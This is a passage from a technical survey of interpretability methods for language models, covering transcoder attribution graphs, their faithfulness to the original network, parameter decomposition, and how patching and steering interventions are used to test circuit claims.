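The swaps are much less informative about where one group should end and another begin, because very different groupings can pass the test about equally well. For the Dallas prompt, probe prompting sorts 458 features into eight groups, while the human diagram has 21 features in five groups. When Birardi and Paulo used each set as the target of swaps from the other 49 states, the automated groups succeeded 40 times and the human ones 38 times.

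A third method groups units by what they do in the graph. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the ordinary MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It calculates how much of each neuron's activity comes from each word of the prompt and how much the neuron contributes to each candidate answer, then clusters neurons that match on both. Neurons in the same group almost never push the answer in opposite directions. With 64 groups, the share of within-group pairs that did so was 0.0%, against 10.3% for a standard clustering method. The researchers still choose the number of groups by hand.

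Arora and colleagues also tested what their labelled groups do. On a prompt about taking pills, Llama gave dangerous advice in about 28% of responses. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as one would expect from the label. But switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%, the opposite of what one would expect from those labels. A language model wrote each label by summarising which words the neurons depend on and which tokens they promote. Such a summary can sound right and still be wrong about the group's effect on the whole response.

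### Whether annotators agree

None of these studies tested whether two competent people annotating the same graph would produce the same diagram. The closest evidence concerns single features or ready-made groups.

Arora and colleagues had an expert and a language model each describe eight groups that researchers had already chosen for the Dallas prompt. They scored each description by the correlation between the group's actual behaviour and another model's predictions based on the description. For what activates the group, the expert averaged 0.779 and the language model 0.774. For what the group promotes, the expert averaged 0.648 and the language model 0.812. The second gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the language model's score was the best of 20 attempts. The test measures how useful the descriptions are for prediction, so two quite different descriptions could score the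 same.

*From Input to Output* (2026) had two people independently rate interpretations of 40 sparse autoencoder features. They agreed closely on how plausible the interpretations were, with a rank correlation of 0.865. They agreed less when categorizing the relation between a feature's inputs and outputs, matching on only 70%, with a Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.576 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Naming a role in a diagram is closer to categorizing than to rating plausibility, so the lower agreement is more relevant to reading diagrams.

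In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated a standard scoring task on 30 features, and GPT-5 mini's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was 0.74.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) found much weaker agreement on which features are worth keeping. A language model and a panel of three psychologists each judged 723 candidates. The psychologists accepted 138 and the model 286, with 103 in common. The model therefore found about three quarters of the features the psychologists accepted, but they had rejected nearly two thirds of its choices. These counts give a $\kappa$ of about 0.31. The psychologists had discussed their disagreements before the comparison, so the panel's figure hides some variation among them.

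Selecting features shapes a diagram more than any other decision, because the reader never sees the features the analyst leaves out. An experiment on whole graphs would take little work by the standards of this field. Several analysts could start from the same unpruned graph, and one could count how often they keep the same features and group them the same way.

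## Whether the substitute reaches the answer the same way

Even if an attribution graph had no error nodes, a correct label on every feature, and nothing pruned, it would describe only how the substitute reached the answer. The original network might have used different steps. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is the degree to which the substitute and the original use the same steps.

A substitute can have low reconstruction error and the same outputs as the original network but still work differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting. Many algorithms turn a shuffled list into the same sorted list, so we can't tell from the sorted list which algorithm produced it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with zero error on its training text could have learned a different function from the original network's.

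Olah thinks researchers, himself included, underestimated what changed when they moved from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder only describes activations, so readable features that reconstruct them are a valid description. A transcoder also models how one set of activations turns into the next, and that model can be wrong even when every feature is readable and the error is low.

He also gives a reason why the two can't differ very much. A transcoder has to reproduce the original's activations after every layer, and two sorting programs that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably be the same program. But a transcoder can still differ from the original within a layer, and a CLT has more freedom to differ because its features can write to layers far beyond the one they read from.

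### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's toy model shows a difference within a single layer. The original network returns the absolute value of each number in a list, using a pair of neurons for each number as in the earlier absolute-value example, but this time the transcoder is trained on both positive and negative numbers. Each number in a training example is zero or, with some fixed probability, a random value between −1 and 1. On this data, the transcoder learns almost exactly the original's neurons.

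Olah then made one particular example appear over and over in the training data:

$$p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, \ldots]$$

When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The feature detects $p$ and writes out $p$. Olah calls it a *datapoint feature*. The original has nothing like it, since it treats $p$ as it treats any other list.

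The sparsity penalty makes the datapoint feature worthwhile. To process $p$ the way the original does, the transcoder needs three active features, one for each 1 in the list, but with the datapoint feature it needs only one. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of how often the example was repeated and how strong the penalty was, so a strong penalty can make up for little repetition. Real training text is full of repeated passages, such as licences and standard notices. A datapoint feature for such a passage would be correct if the language model had memorised it too, but we couldn't tell from the transcoder's error whether it had.

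### Matching slopes as well as values

The two mechanisms give the same output at $p$ but respond differently to a small change in the input. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the datapoint feature has an activation of $3 - 2 = 1$ at $p$ and gives the correct output, (1, 1, 1) in the first three places. If the first number is lowered to 0.9, the original returns (0.9, 1, 1). The datapoint feature's activation falls to 0.9, and because it writes the same amount in all three places, it returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

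This suggests training the transcoder to match the original's derivatives as well as its outputs. For the first three numbers, the Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

*Jacobian matching* adds the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices to the training loss. Here that sum is 6, one for each entry off the diagonal. For a model whose vectors have thousands of entries, the full matrices would have millions, so Olah multiplies both by the same random vector $v$ and penalises

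$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{TC}}\, v \rVert^2,$$

which is cheap to compute and gives the same answer on average, up to a constant. In the example, if each entry of $v$ is +1 or −1 at random, the penalty is 12 when all three signs agree (a quarter of the time) and 4 otherwise, which averages to 6.

With this penalty the datapoint feature disappeared, though the features for the three repeated numbers stayed slightly distorted. Olah doesn't present the penalty as a finished solution. A transcoder can artificially match the Jacobian by learning features with very large weights and very negative thresholds. A feature such as $\text{ReLU}(100x - 99.9)$ has an activation of only 0.1 at $x = 1$ but a slope of 100, so it can correct the Jacobian while adding little to a penalty on total activity. The tanh penalty reduces this problem because it comes closer to counting active features.

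Matching the original network's Jacobian exactly may not be desirable. If the network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, its Jacobian will contain one large effect for the active concept and nine small ones that are by-products of superposition. An exact match would have to reproduce the small effects too. Olah describes the note as preliminary, to be read with low confidence, and a one-layer toy model can't show how often transcoders of real models memorise things the models don't.

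### A circuit with a step missing

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), whose team includes Georg Lange, demonstrates a failure that involves two layers. The team set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The inputs are +1 or −1. Layer 0 has four neurons,

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1),$$

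and layer 1 has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

If a and b differ, then e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, then g or h is 1. The sum reaches 2 only when both pairs differ, so $i$ is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. People wrote this mechanism, so there is no doubt that layer 1 uses what layer 0 computed.

The team then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, and under enough sparsity pressure none of its layer-1 features activated. Instead, layer-0 features computed $i$ directly from the four inputs. The CLT relied on only eight features. Four of them each recognised one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and the other four detected that one of the XORs was false. An attribution graph from this CLT would show two parallel one-step circuits, from the inputs to the XOR results and from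 the inputs to the final answer, with no connection from the XOR results to the answer.

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) trained on the same network kept the second step. They too could have computed the answer directly from the original inputs, which are still in the residual stream when layer 1 reads it. But their layer-1 features had nonzero weights only for e, f, g and h.

### Why skipping is cheap

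The team attributes this to the sparsity penalty, which rises with each feature a CLT activates but hardly at all with the number of layers that feature writes to. The penalty depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{9} = 3$, whereas nine features that each write one of those vectors would total 9. The tanh in the penalty further reduces the effect of writing to more layers, since a strongly active feature adds about 1 however many layers it reaches. Once an early feature is active, it can therefore also write the results of later layers with little added penalty, and the features that would have computed those results can stay off.

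The Boolean model is an imperfect example of this incentive, because copying the original's neurons would have activated fewer units. On an average input, 1.25 of the original's five neurons are active, while the CLT that the team analysed in detail used about two features. The shortcut may come partly from how the team standardised the activations before training, which gives an "off" neuron a nonzero value that the CLT has to reproduce.

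An obvious fix is to add up the lengths of the decoder vectors separately, so that writing to nine layers counts as 9. The team proposed this but hadn't tested it. Someone who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported informally that it made little difference to how activity was spread across layers. The tanh may be part of the reason, since it levels off for a long decoder however the length is measured. The team also suggested letting each feature write only to the next five or so layers. For an 80-layer model, that would cut the number of layer-to-layer decoders from 3,240 to about 400 and save a lot of compute, but a feature could still skip steps within its window. Jacobian matching, applied to each layer separately, should catch the error in the Boolean model. When the expression is true, raising $e$ at the input of layer 1 raises $i$ in the original, but the CLT has no active layer-1 feature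 to respond.

### Amplification or a further step

When several layers in a row only amplify the same signal, a single CLT feature is a fair summary of them. But the CLT's weights look the same whether a feature persists through ten layers or the CLT takes a shortcut that skips ten layers of computation.

On the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the seven-step Copenhagen path in the PLT graph looks like plain amplification, but Ameisen and colleagues also saw the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, starting a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. They conclude that, if it also happens in the original model, their CLT is mechanistically unfaithful on this prompt. The condition matters because they found the chain in a set of PLTs, which is also a substitute for the original model.

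A researcher could separate the two cases by blocking the signal in question from passing from one layer to the next in the original network, while leaving everything else alone. If the layers only repeat each other, most of the behaviour should survive, but if the later layer needs the earlier one's result, the behaviour should break, as it does in the Boolean model.

### Signs of it in real models

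Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange's team looked for side effects that their explanation predicts. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and 12 to 15 active on average. Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs, which they trained jointly in the same way, had similar numbers of active features in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't come from the activations.

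They also compared graphs of Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts, adding up layer by layer the contributions to the top answer. The total rose steadily with depth when they used PLTs, but almost all of it came from layers 0 and 1 when they used a CLT. The CLT and the PLTs came from different research groups, so differences in training could explain part of the contrast, though they would have to be large to explain all of it.

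Their most detailed case is the MIT software licence, where Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the word, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The second group isn't specific to licences. It activated at the expected place on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Pushing it in the negative direction made Gemma write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

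The CLT graph has no counterpart to this group. Its features for "sell" connect mostly to features in layers 0 and 1 that respond to individual tokens or are active almost everywhere. A reader of the PLT graph would conclude that Gemma applies ordinary grammar and adds a small memorised correction, while a reader of the CLT graph would conclude that it recites the licence from memory. These conclusions imply different behaviour on a licence that Gemma has never seen.

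The team concedes that the CLT could be right about this prompt and the PLTs could have invented the extra step. The steering results make that less likely, because they come from Gemma itself and include text that it can't have memorised. But steering along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce "sell" in this licence. The other evidence is weaker. The CLT's activity would be concentrated in early layers if it took shortcuts, but also if Gemma's early layers really did most of the computation.

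### Whether it matters if the answers agree

One critic of the Boolean result said he cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and proposed testing the CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1. Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on new inputs. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and their outputs would match on every input.

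The critic's test is easy to try on a simplified version of the CLT's lookup table that has one feature per true combination. The feature for (1, −1, 1, −1) is $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, the other three use the signs of their own combinations, and the answer is the sum of the four. This lookup table gives the right answer on all 16 original inputs. The table below compares it with the original network on a few inputs.

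| Input (a, b, c, d) | Original | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (3, −1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (4, −1, 0, 0) | 3 | 4 |

At (3, −1, 0, 0), c and d are equal, so the second XOR is false and the expression should be false too. But the original network outputs 2. Its neuron $e$ is $3 + 1 - 1 = 3$, and layer 1 only requires the sum of its four inputs to exceed 1, so one large XOR signal can replace two normal ones. A person who knew the two-step mechanism could have predicted this.

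A lookup table need not do the same, since the input is not one of its entries. This table still gives 2, because the input happens to activate two of its features at strength 1 each. On either side of that input, the table and the original network give different outputs. The trained CLT has different weights and might differ from both. The critic is right that new inputs can expose a shortcut, but a single new input may not.

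Lange's multiplication example is harder for the critic, but the two models in it still differ observably. Changing the running total halfway through would alter the answer of the model that adds repeatedly, while the other model has no running total to change. The original Boolean model and its CLT also respond differently to an intervention. On (1, −1, 1, −1), setting $e$ to zero after layer 0 lowers the original's answer from 1 to 0, but the CLT's answer stays at 1 because its layer-0 features have already written the answer for layer 1.

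How much the difference matters therefore depends on what someone wants to do with the graph. A shortcut that predicts the right answer on every relevant input is good enough for forecasting answers, but not for deciding which part of the network to edit, or for checking whether a model works through intermediate steps or recalls a memorised answer, which is the question in the licence example. Another commenter asked whether it mattered that the CLT used one step if one step was enough. Lange answered that the CLT is meant to teach people how the original network solved the task, and the original used two steps.

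### When several circuits fit

Comparing outputs can also leave a researcher unable to choose between several explanations. For example, a network with two hidden layers of two neurons that has learned XOR is small enough that a researcher can list every possible subcircuit, meaning every choice of neurons and connections to keep. Several give the right answer on all four inputs, and many of these are not contained in one another. Preferring the smallest doesn't settle the choice, because different subcircuits can have the same number of connections.

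Harder tests don't settle the choice either. In one such search, adding noise to the inputs and multiplying them by ten did not distinguish the two leading candidates. When the network had learned from noise-free examples, one candidate did better on the noisy inputs and another on the enlarged ones. If the choice is ambiguous for a network with four hidden neurons and a known task, a circuit that reproduces a language model's answer on a few prompts is unlikely to be the only one that could.

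### Splitting the weights instead of replacing them

A transcoder has many more units than the MLP it replaces, and often a different kind of nonlinearity, so it can carry out computations that the original architecture couldn't. *Parameter decomposition* avoids this by splitting the original network's own weights into parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) developed a version that recovered known mechanisms in toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

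They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c \vec{U}_c \vec{V}_c^{\,T},$$

where each piece reads one direction of its input, $\vec{V}_c$, and writes one direction of its output, $\vec{U}_c$. A correction term makes the sum exact. A second network learns to estimate which pieces matter at each token, and training pushes that number down.

The crucial requirement is that the pieces that supposedly don't matter can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output much. Removing them all at once would be too weak a test. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one shifts the logit by 5, so both matter. A more serious cheat would be to make up a separate piece for every training example, which reproduces the original's output on that example and counts as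 unimportant on all the others. This would be a lookup table with no information about the original's mechanism. It fails the stricter test because pieces for other examples, left partly switched on, would spoil the output. Olah's datapoint feature is the same kind of cheat, and the usual training loss for transcoders doesn't include a test like this one.

Nobody can try every combination, so the 2025 method removed random amounts. The 2026 method also searches for the combinations that cause the largest error, adjusting them step by step.

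The value of the adversarial search is clearest on the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for a small set of pieces that yields this word without using the search, and they found six. Four carry the femaleness of "princess" forward, and two detect the verb "lost". With the search, they found a graph of 150 pieces. The table gives the probability of "her" when they removed the other pieces in different ways.

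| Pieces kept in full | Others removed as estimated | Others removed by random amounts | Others removed adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The adversarial result shows that the six pieces leave out most of the computation, although they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does and still produce "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". They can produce the right word, but they can't counteract the rest of the network when it favours other words. Even the 150-piece graph is incomplete, since adversarial removal lowers the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues expect much of the existing work on finding circuits to have this problem, because most of it tests circuits without an adversary.

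The decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 are needed at an average token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas larger transcoder dictionaries for the same model kept splitting their features into narrower ones. With the standard training losses, the decomposition lost less accuracy than PLTs or CLTs with the same number of active units. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all the methods on matched objectives, though the transcoders then did worse on measures they hadn't been trained for.

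The decomposition isn't a full account of the original model either. Running only the pieces marked as important raises the prediction loss from 2.71 to about 3, which the original had reached after roughly a tenth of its training compute. The adversarial guarantee is also limited, because the divergence from the original's predictions grows from 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search to 25 after 160 steps. The researchers also changed by hand what one piece writes so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect and disturbed the rest of the model's output less, even though the researchers had picked a task that suited their method.

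Requiring a decomposition to be robust to every possible removal may be too strict. A search for removals that change the output can succeed by combining tiny amounts of interference from unused pieces, so a strict rule could reject a decomposition that most people would accept as correct. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the removals and edits that someone would realistically make. They don't yet know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single prompts into an explanation of the whole model.

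## Testing a graph by intervening on the original network

Researchers can test an attribution graph by predicting from it what should happen when a feature changes, then making that change in the original model. For example, if the graph has a path from feature A through feature B to the token X, lowering A should lower B and make X less probable.

Haiku's graph for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" features to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the features in this experiment belong to the transcoder, while the answer comes from the original model. A transcoder that misrepresented the original's computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear,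 so the check is partly independent of the transcoder. It is less independent when a researcher measures a later feature instead of the answer, because that measurement uses the transcoder's encoder.

### Constrained patching

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so subtracting its decoder vector at each layer as the model runs can count its effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 5 units in some direction at layer 1 and another 5 at layer 3, and the original network's layer-3 MLP produces its 5 only in response to the 5 from layer 1. Subtracting 5 at layer 1 already reduces the layer-3 MLP's output to 0, so subtracting another 5 at layer 3 leaves −5 there instead of the correct value, 0.

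Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*, which fixes the MLP outputs before the changed run begins:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the feature activations, MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature $s$, a factor $M$ by which to multiply its activation $a_s$, and a range of layers.
3. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, compute what the MLP output would be with the new activation:

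$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\, a_s\, W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}.$$

4. Run the model again, holding the MLP outputs in the range at these values and the attention patterns at their recorded values. MLPs after the range compute their outputs as usual from whatever they now receive.
5. Measure the later features and the logits.

Setting $M$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to −1 subtracts twice its contribution. In the example, if $M = 0$ and the range includes layer 3, that layer's output is $5 - 5 = 0$ regardless of what its MLP would have computed.

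### Iterative patching and the effects that come free

Constrained patching blocks knock-on effects inside the range, because the MLP outputs there can't respond to the change. *Iterative patching* includes these effects by recomputing the features in the range, layer by layer, and writing their new values into the layers above. But the recomputed values come from the transcoder, and errors build up as it repeatedly encodes and decodes. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for validating graphs. Hanna and colleagues report that the *circuit-tracer* library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option.

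A small example shows what each method can detect. Suppose feature A in layer 1 is the only input to feature B in layer 2 and contributes 6 to it. Feature C in layer 5 has a value of 8, with 5 coming from B and 3 directly from A. A writes only to layer 1, and normalization stays fixed. A researcher sets A to zero. The table compares two cases. In the first, the original model uses the step through B. In the second, the step exists only in the transcoder, and the original's layer-2 MLP would have written the same output without A.

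| Method | B afterwards | C if the step is real | C if the transcoder invented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, layer 1 only | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Constrained, layers 1–4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Iterative, layers 1–4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B falls to zero every time because its value is the sum of its incoming edges, and the researcher has removed the only one. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects when attention is frozen, and that confirmation is guaranteed when the range of layers ends at the target feature's layer. Readers therefore learn almost nothing about the original model from a paper that reports only that suppressing A suppressed B.

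The value of C can distinguish the two cases only if the constrained range ends early enough for the original network's MLPs to respond. With the longer range, the layer-2 output can't change, so C is 5 in both cases. With iterative patching, the transcoder supplies the step through B even if the original network has no such step.

### Suppressing parts of 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues tested the addition graph by setting each group of features in turn to the negative of its original value. Suppressing the "_6" features at 36 lowered the "_6 + _9" features, as the arithmetic nearly guarantees. It also lowered the later features for a sum ending in 5 and for a sum ending in 95, while the path that estimates the size of the answer stayed mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98 with confidence. Suppressing the low-precision features for the two numbers disrupted the estimate of size without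 affecting the last-digit path.

The graph implies only that the last digit should change and the first should stay the same. Both of Haiku's answers fit that: 98 with the 6 suppressed, and 91 with the "_9" features suppressed. Haiku might have reached 98 by adding 9 to itself after losing the 6, but the same reasoning predicts 92 in the second case, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers to be skeptical of such numerology.

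Ameisen and colleagues also intervened on the intermediate steps. This matters because changing an earlier feature could change both an intermediate feature and the output, even if the intermediate feature had no effect on the output. Negatively steering the "_6 + _9" features spread Haiku's answers over a range of about five numbers, and doing the same to the "sum ends in 95" features spread them more widely. Both groups of features therefore affect the answer.

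The acronym graph passed a similar test. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the "say DA_" features, which are two steps away from the words. For Michael Jordan, suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but affected the other group less. This fits the two parallel paths in the graph.

### Influence scores against measured effects

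These case studies cover a few hand-picked paths. To test graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, using constrained patching over the feature's own layer and the next two. For each removed feature, they compared the relative change in each later feature with the influence the graph assigned between the two. The average Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, was 0.72.

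The figure is encouraging, but it combines direct effects, where the setup nearly guarantees agreement, with effects along longer paths, where the graph can be wrong. Both quantities are also absolute values, so a pair of features still counts as a match if the graph shows one feature raising the other but the intervention shows it lowering the other by a similar amount.

*DifFRACT* ran a related test on an image model, removing one feature at one position and leaving the rest of the original network free to respond. For each of 86 graphs from the project's own case studies, it took the 30 most influential features and compared predicted with actual effects for all 870 ordered pairs. The mean correlation was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features, and correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Where the predicted influence was low or moderate,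 pairs with similar predictions could have actual effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. Such predictions help a researcher decide which interventions to run, but they are too imprecise to replace the interventions.

Accurate predictions of feature values may not lead to accurate predictions of behaviour either. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) studies graphs between autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Reselecting the strongest features after an intervention made its predictions of feature values far more accurate. In its patching test, however, these more accurate values predicted the model's behaviour less accurately.

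### Perturbing both models in the same way

A more demanding test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compare all the later effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this for 18L with attention patterns frozen in both models. They perturbed the models in random directions, along features' encoder vectors, and by changing features in earlier layers. They consider the last kind of perturbation the closest to what the model normally encounters.

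One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of vectors, not their sizes. At a similarity of 0.8, the error is at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ whatever the vectors' lengths, so most of the error here seems to come from the difference in direction. This is a rough reading because both figures are averages.

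The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction of the response drifts gradually, but its size can be far off, and larger dictionaries make this worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization is the cause, since the local replacement model can't rescale its activations as the original does. PLTs had a lower error than CLTs after one layer, but errors then accumulated slightly faster in the largest PLTs.

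Despite these results, the successful case studies trace effects across many layers, but their test is easier. They check whether a few groups of features move in the expected direction, usually at a layer chosen to show the effect, while the whole-model comparison also counts every small discrepancy. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level", with predictions much worse many layers downstream.

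### Choices the analyst makes

**Steering strength.** Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little to notice, so Ameisen and colleagues commonly multiply its activation by a negative factor instead. When they add a feature that was off, they often give it far more than its typical activation. They call their choice of factors ad hoc. Suppressing "say _A" in the acronym graph had a minor effect on the answer at a factor of −1 but a visible one at −5.

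A reasonable defence of negative factors is that the transcoder may capture only part of a mechanism. Suppose a concept contributes 10 to some target, and the features in the graph account for 5 of it, with the rest in error nodes or missing features. Setting the known features to zero leaves 5, whereas multiplying them by −1 subtracts 10 and leaves 0. The factor −1 is right here only because the features capture exactly half of the contribution, and in practice the analyst doesn't know the share.

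Setting a feature to a negative activation puts the original model in a state it never normally encounters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful attribution as one that predicts the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and it allows edits to concepts only within the range of activations observed in practice. Most negative steering would fall outside that family. A negative value may also fail to suppress anything. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) checked the features he was trying to suppress in seven experiments on small open models and found that all of them were already off at the position where the intervention worked, so giving them a negative value only added their reversed decoder vectors to the model.

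An intervention usually changes a whole supernode at once. A group of six features passes the test even if one of them produces the entire effect, so the result supports the group's label but provides little evidence about each member.

For each group in the acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues used the end layer that suppressed the answer most. Suppose an irrelevant group had a 5% chance of producing a convincing effect at any given end layer. The CLT for 18L has 17 layers, so if their results were independent, the group would have a $1 - 0.95^{17}$, or 58%, chance of producing a convincing effect in at least one of them. Neighbouring layers probably give similar results, which would make the true figure lower, but still above 5%.

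The graph can sometimes constrain this choice of range. The "Analytics" features affect the answer mostly through groups in layer 13 and beyond. Constrained patching stops those groups from responding once the range covers them, so the features' effect should level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extends further. Checking the shape of the whole curve is a better test than checking only its highest point.

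If the analyst chose the strength, group and layer after seeing the results, a pass shows only that some combination of them produces the expected effect. The strength of that evidence depends on how specific the effect is. Many kinds of damage make the right answer less likely, but few produce a particular new one, as Birardi and Paulo's random-feature controls showed. It would be easy to tune the strength until the probability of "Austin" falls, but much harder to get "Sacramento" that way.

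Defensible analysis choices can change the conclusion as well as the size of the effect. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared pairs of reasonable analyses of circuits built from a model's components, holding circuit size fixed. In 27% of pairs, the two analyses attributed the behaviour to different parts of the model, a rate above the threshold set in advance. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, in 38% of pairs, so the discovered circuits do carry information. These circuits aren't attribution graphs, and the rate for graphs could be higher or lower.

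### Controls and predictions fixed in advance

The simplest control is to repeat the intervention on features the graph doesn't single out. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) added noise to the features of a circuit, then added the same amount of noise to the same number of random features outside it. Adding noise to the circuit's features changed the model's loss substantially more at all four noise levels. This shows that the method finds features that matter, but it doesn't test whether they are connected as the graph shows, because any method that found important features would pass.

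Jacopin's study is more useful here because he fixed several of his criteria before running the experiments, and the results did not meet some of them. He started from a result of Lindsey and colleagues, who had Haiku complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Replacing them with a feature for "green" changed the rhyme, but only when this was done at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues took this as evidence that Haiku plans its rhymes.

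Jacopin ran a similar intervention on seven combinations of small open models and CLTs. In every one, the effect was concentrated at a single position, as in Haiku, but this was at or next to the last token of the prompt. When he injected random features in three of the combinations, they also made the tokens they most promote more probable at the last position in 25 of 30 draws, so an effect at a single position is not specific to rhyme features. In two of the three combinations, however, the rhyme feature had a much larger effect than the random ones. On Gemma 2 2B, it raised the probability of the injected word to 0.48, while no random feature raised its own token above 0.000004. The figures were 0.85 and 0.003 for Llama 3.2 1B. They were 0.009 and 0.002 for a small Qwen model, which Jacopin did not count as evidence for the feature.

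Jacopin's registered criterion for the random controls was that they should raise the probability of the target word by less than a factor of ten. Only Gemma passed. For common words such as "that", the starting probability was so small that many random features exceeded the limit. Jacopin reported the failure and recommended using absolute probabilities instead. Ratios also exaggerated the importance of the analyst's choices. On the small Qwen model, swapping one injected feature for another changed the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the starting probability, but the larger effect still brought the probability to only 0.009. The best steering strength varied from 1 to 25 across the seven combinations.

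For a test in which the model wrote a whole line after the intervention at the line break, he also decided in advance to measure success by how often the line ended in the new rhyme. On Gemma, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but only 38 lines ended in the new rhyme, compared with 21 without any intervention. None of the four combinations he tested differed clearly from its baseline. If he had chosen the measure afterwards, he could have counted the word's appearance anywhere in the line and reported success in nearly every Gemma sample.

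These results don't refute the Haiku finding, because the models are far smaller and Jacopin found his features from their decoder vectors, without attribution graphs. Researchers testing a graph still need to decide in advance what counts as success. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* notes that Hanna and Ameisen built their study of planning around two conditions that could fail: the model must represent the planned token before producing it, and that representation must have a causal effect on the token. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical thresholds, because a researcher who misses one can't quietly weaken the claim. According to the paper, its thresholds exposed a case where a fast, gradient-based estimate of intervention effects was negatively correlated with the measured effects.

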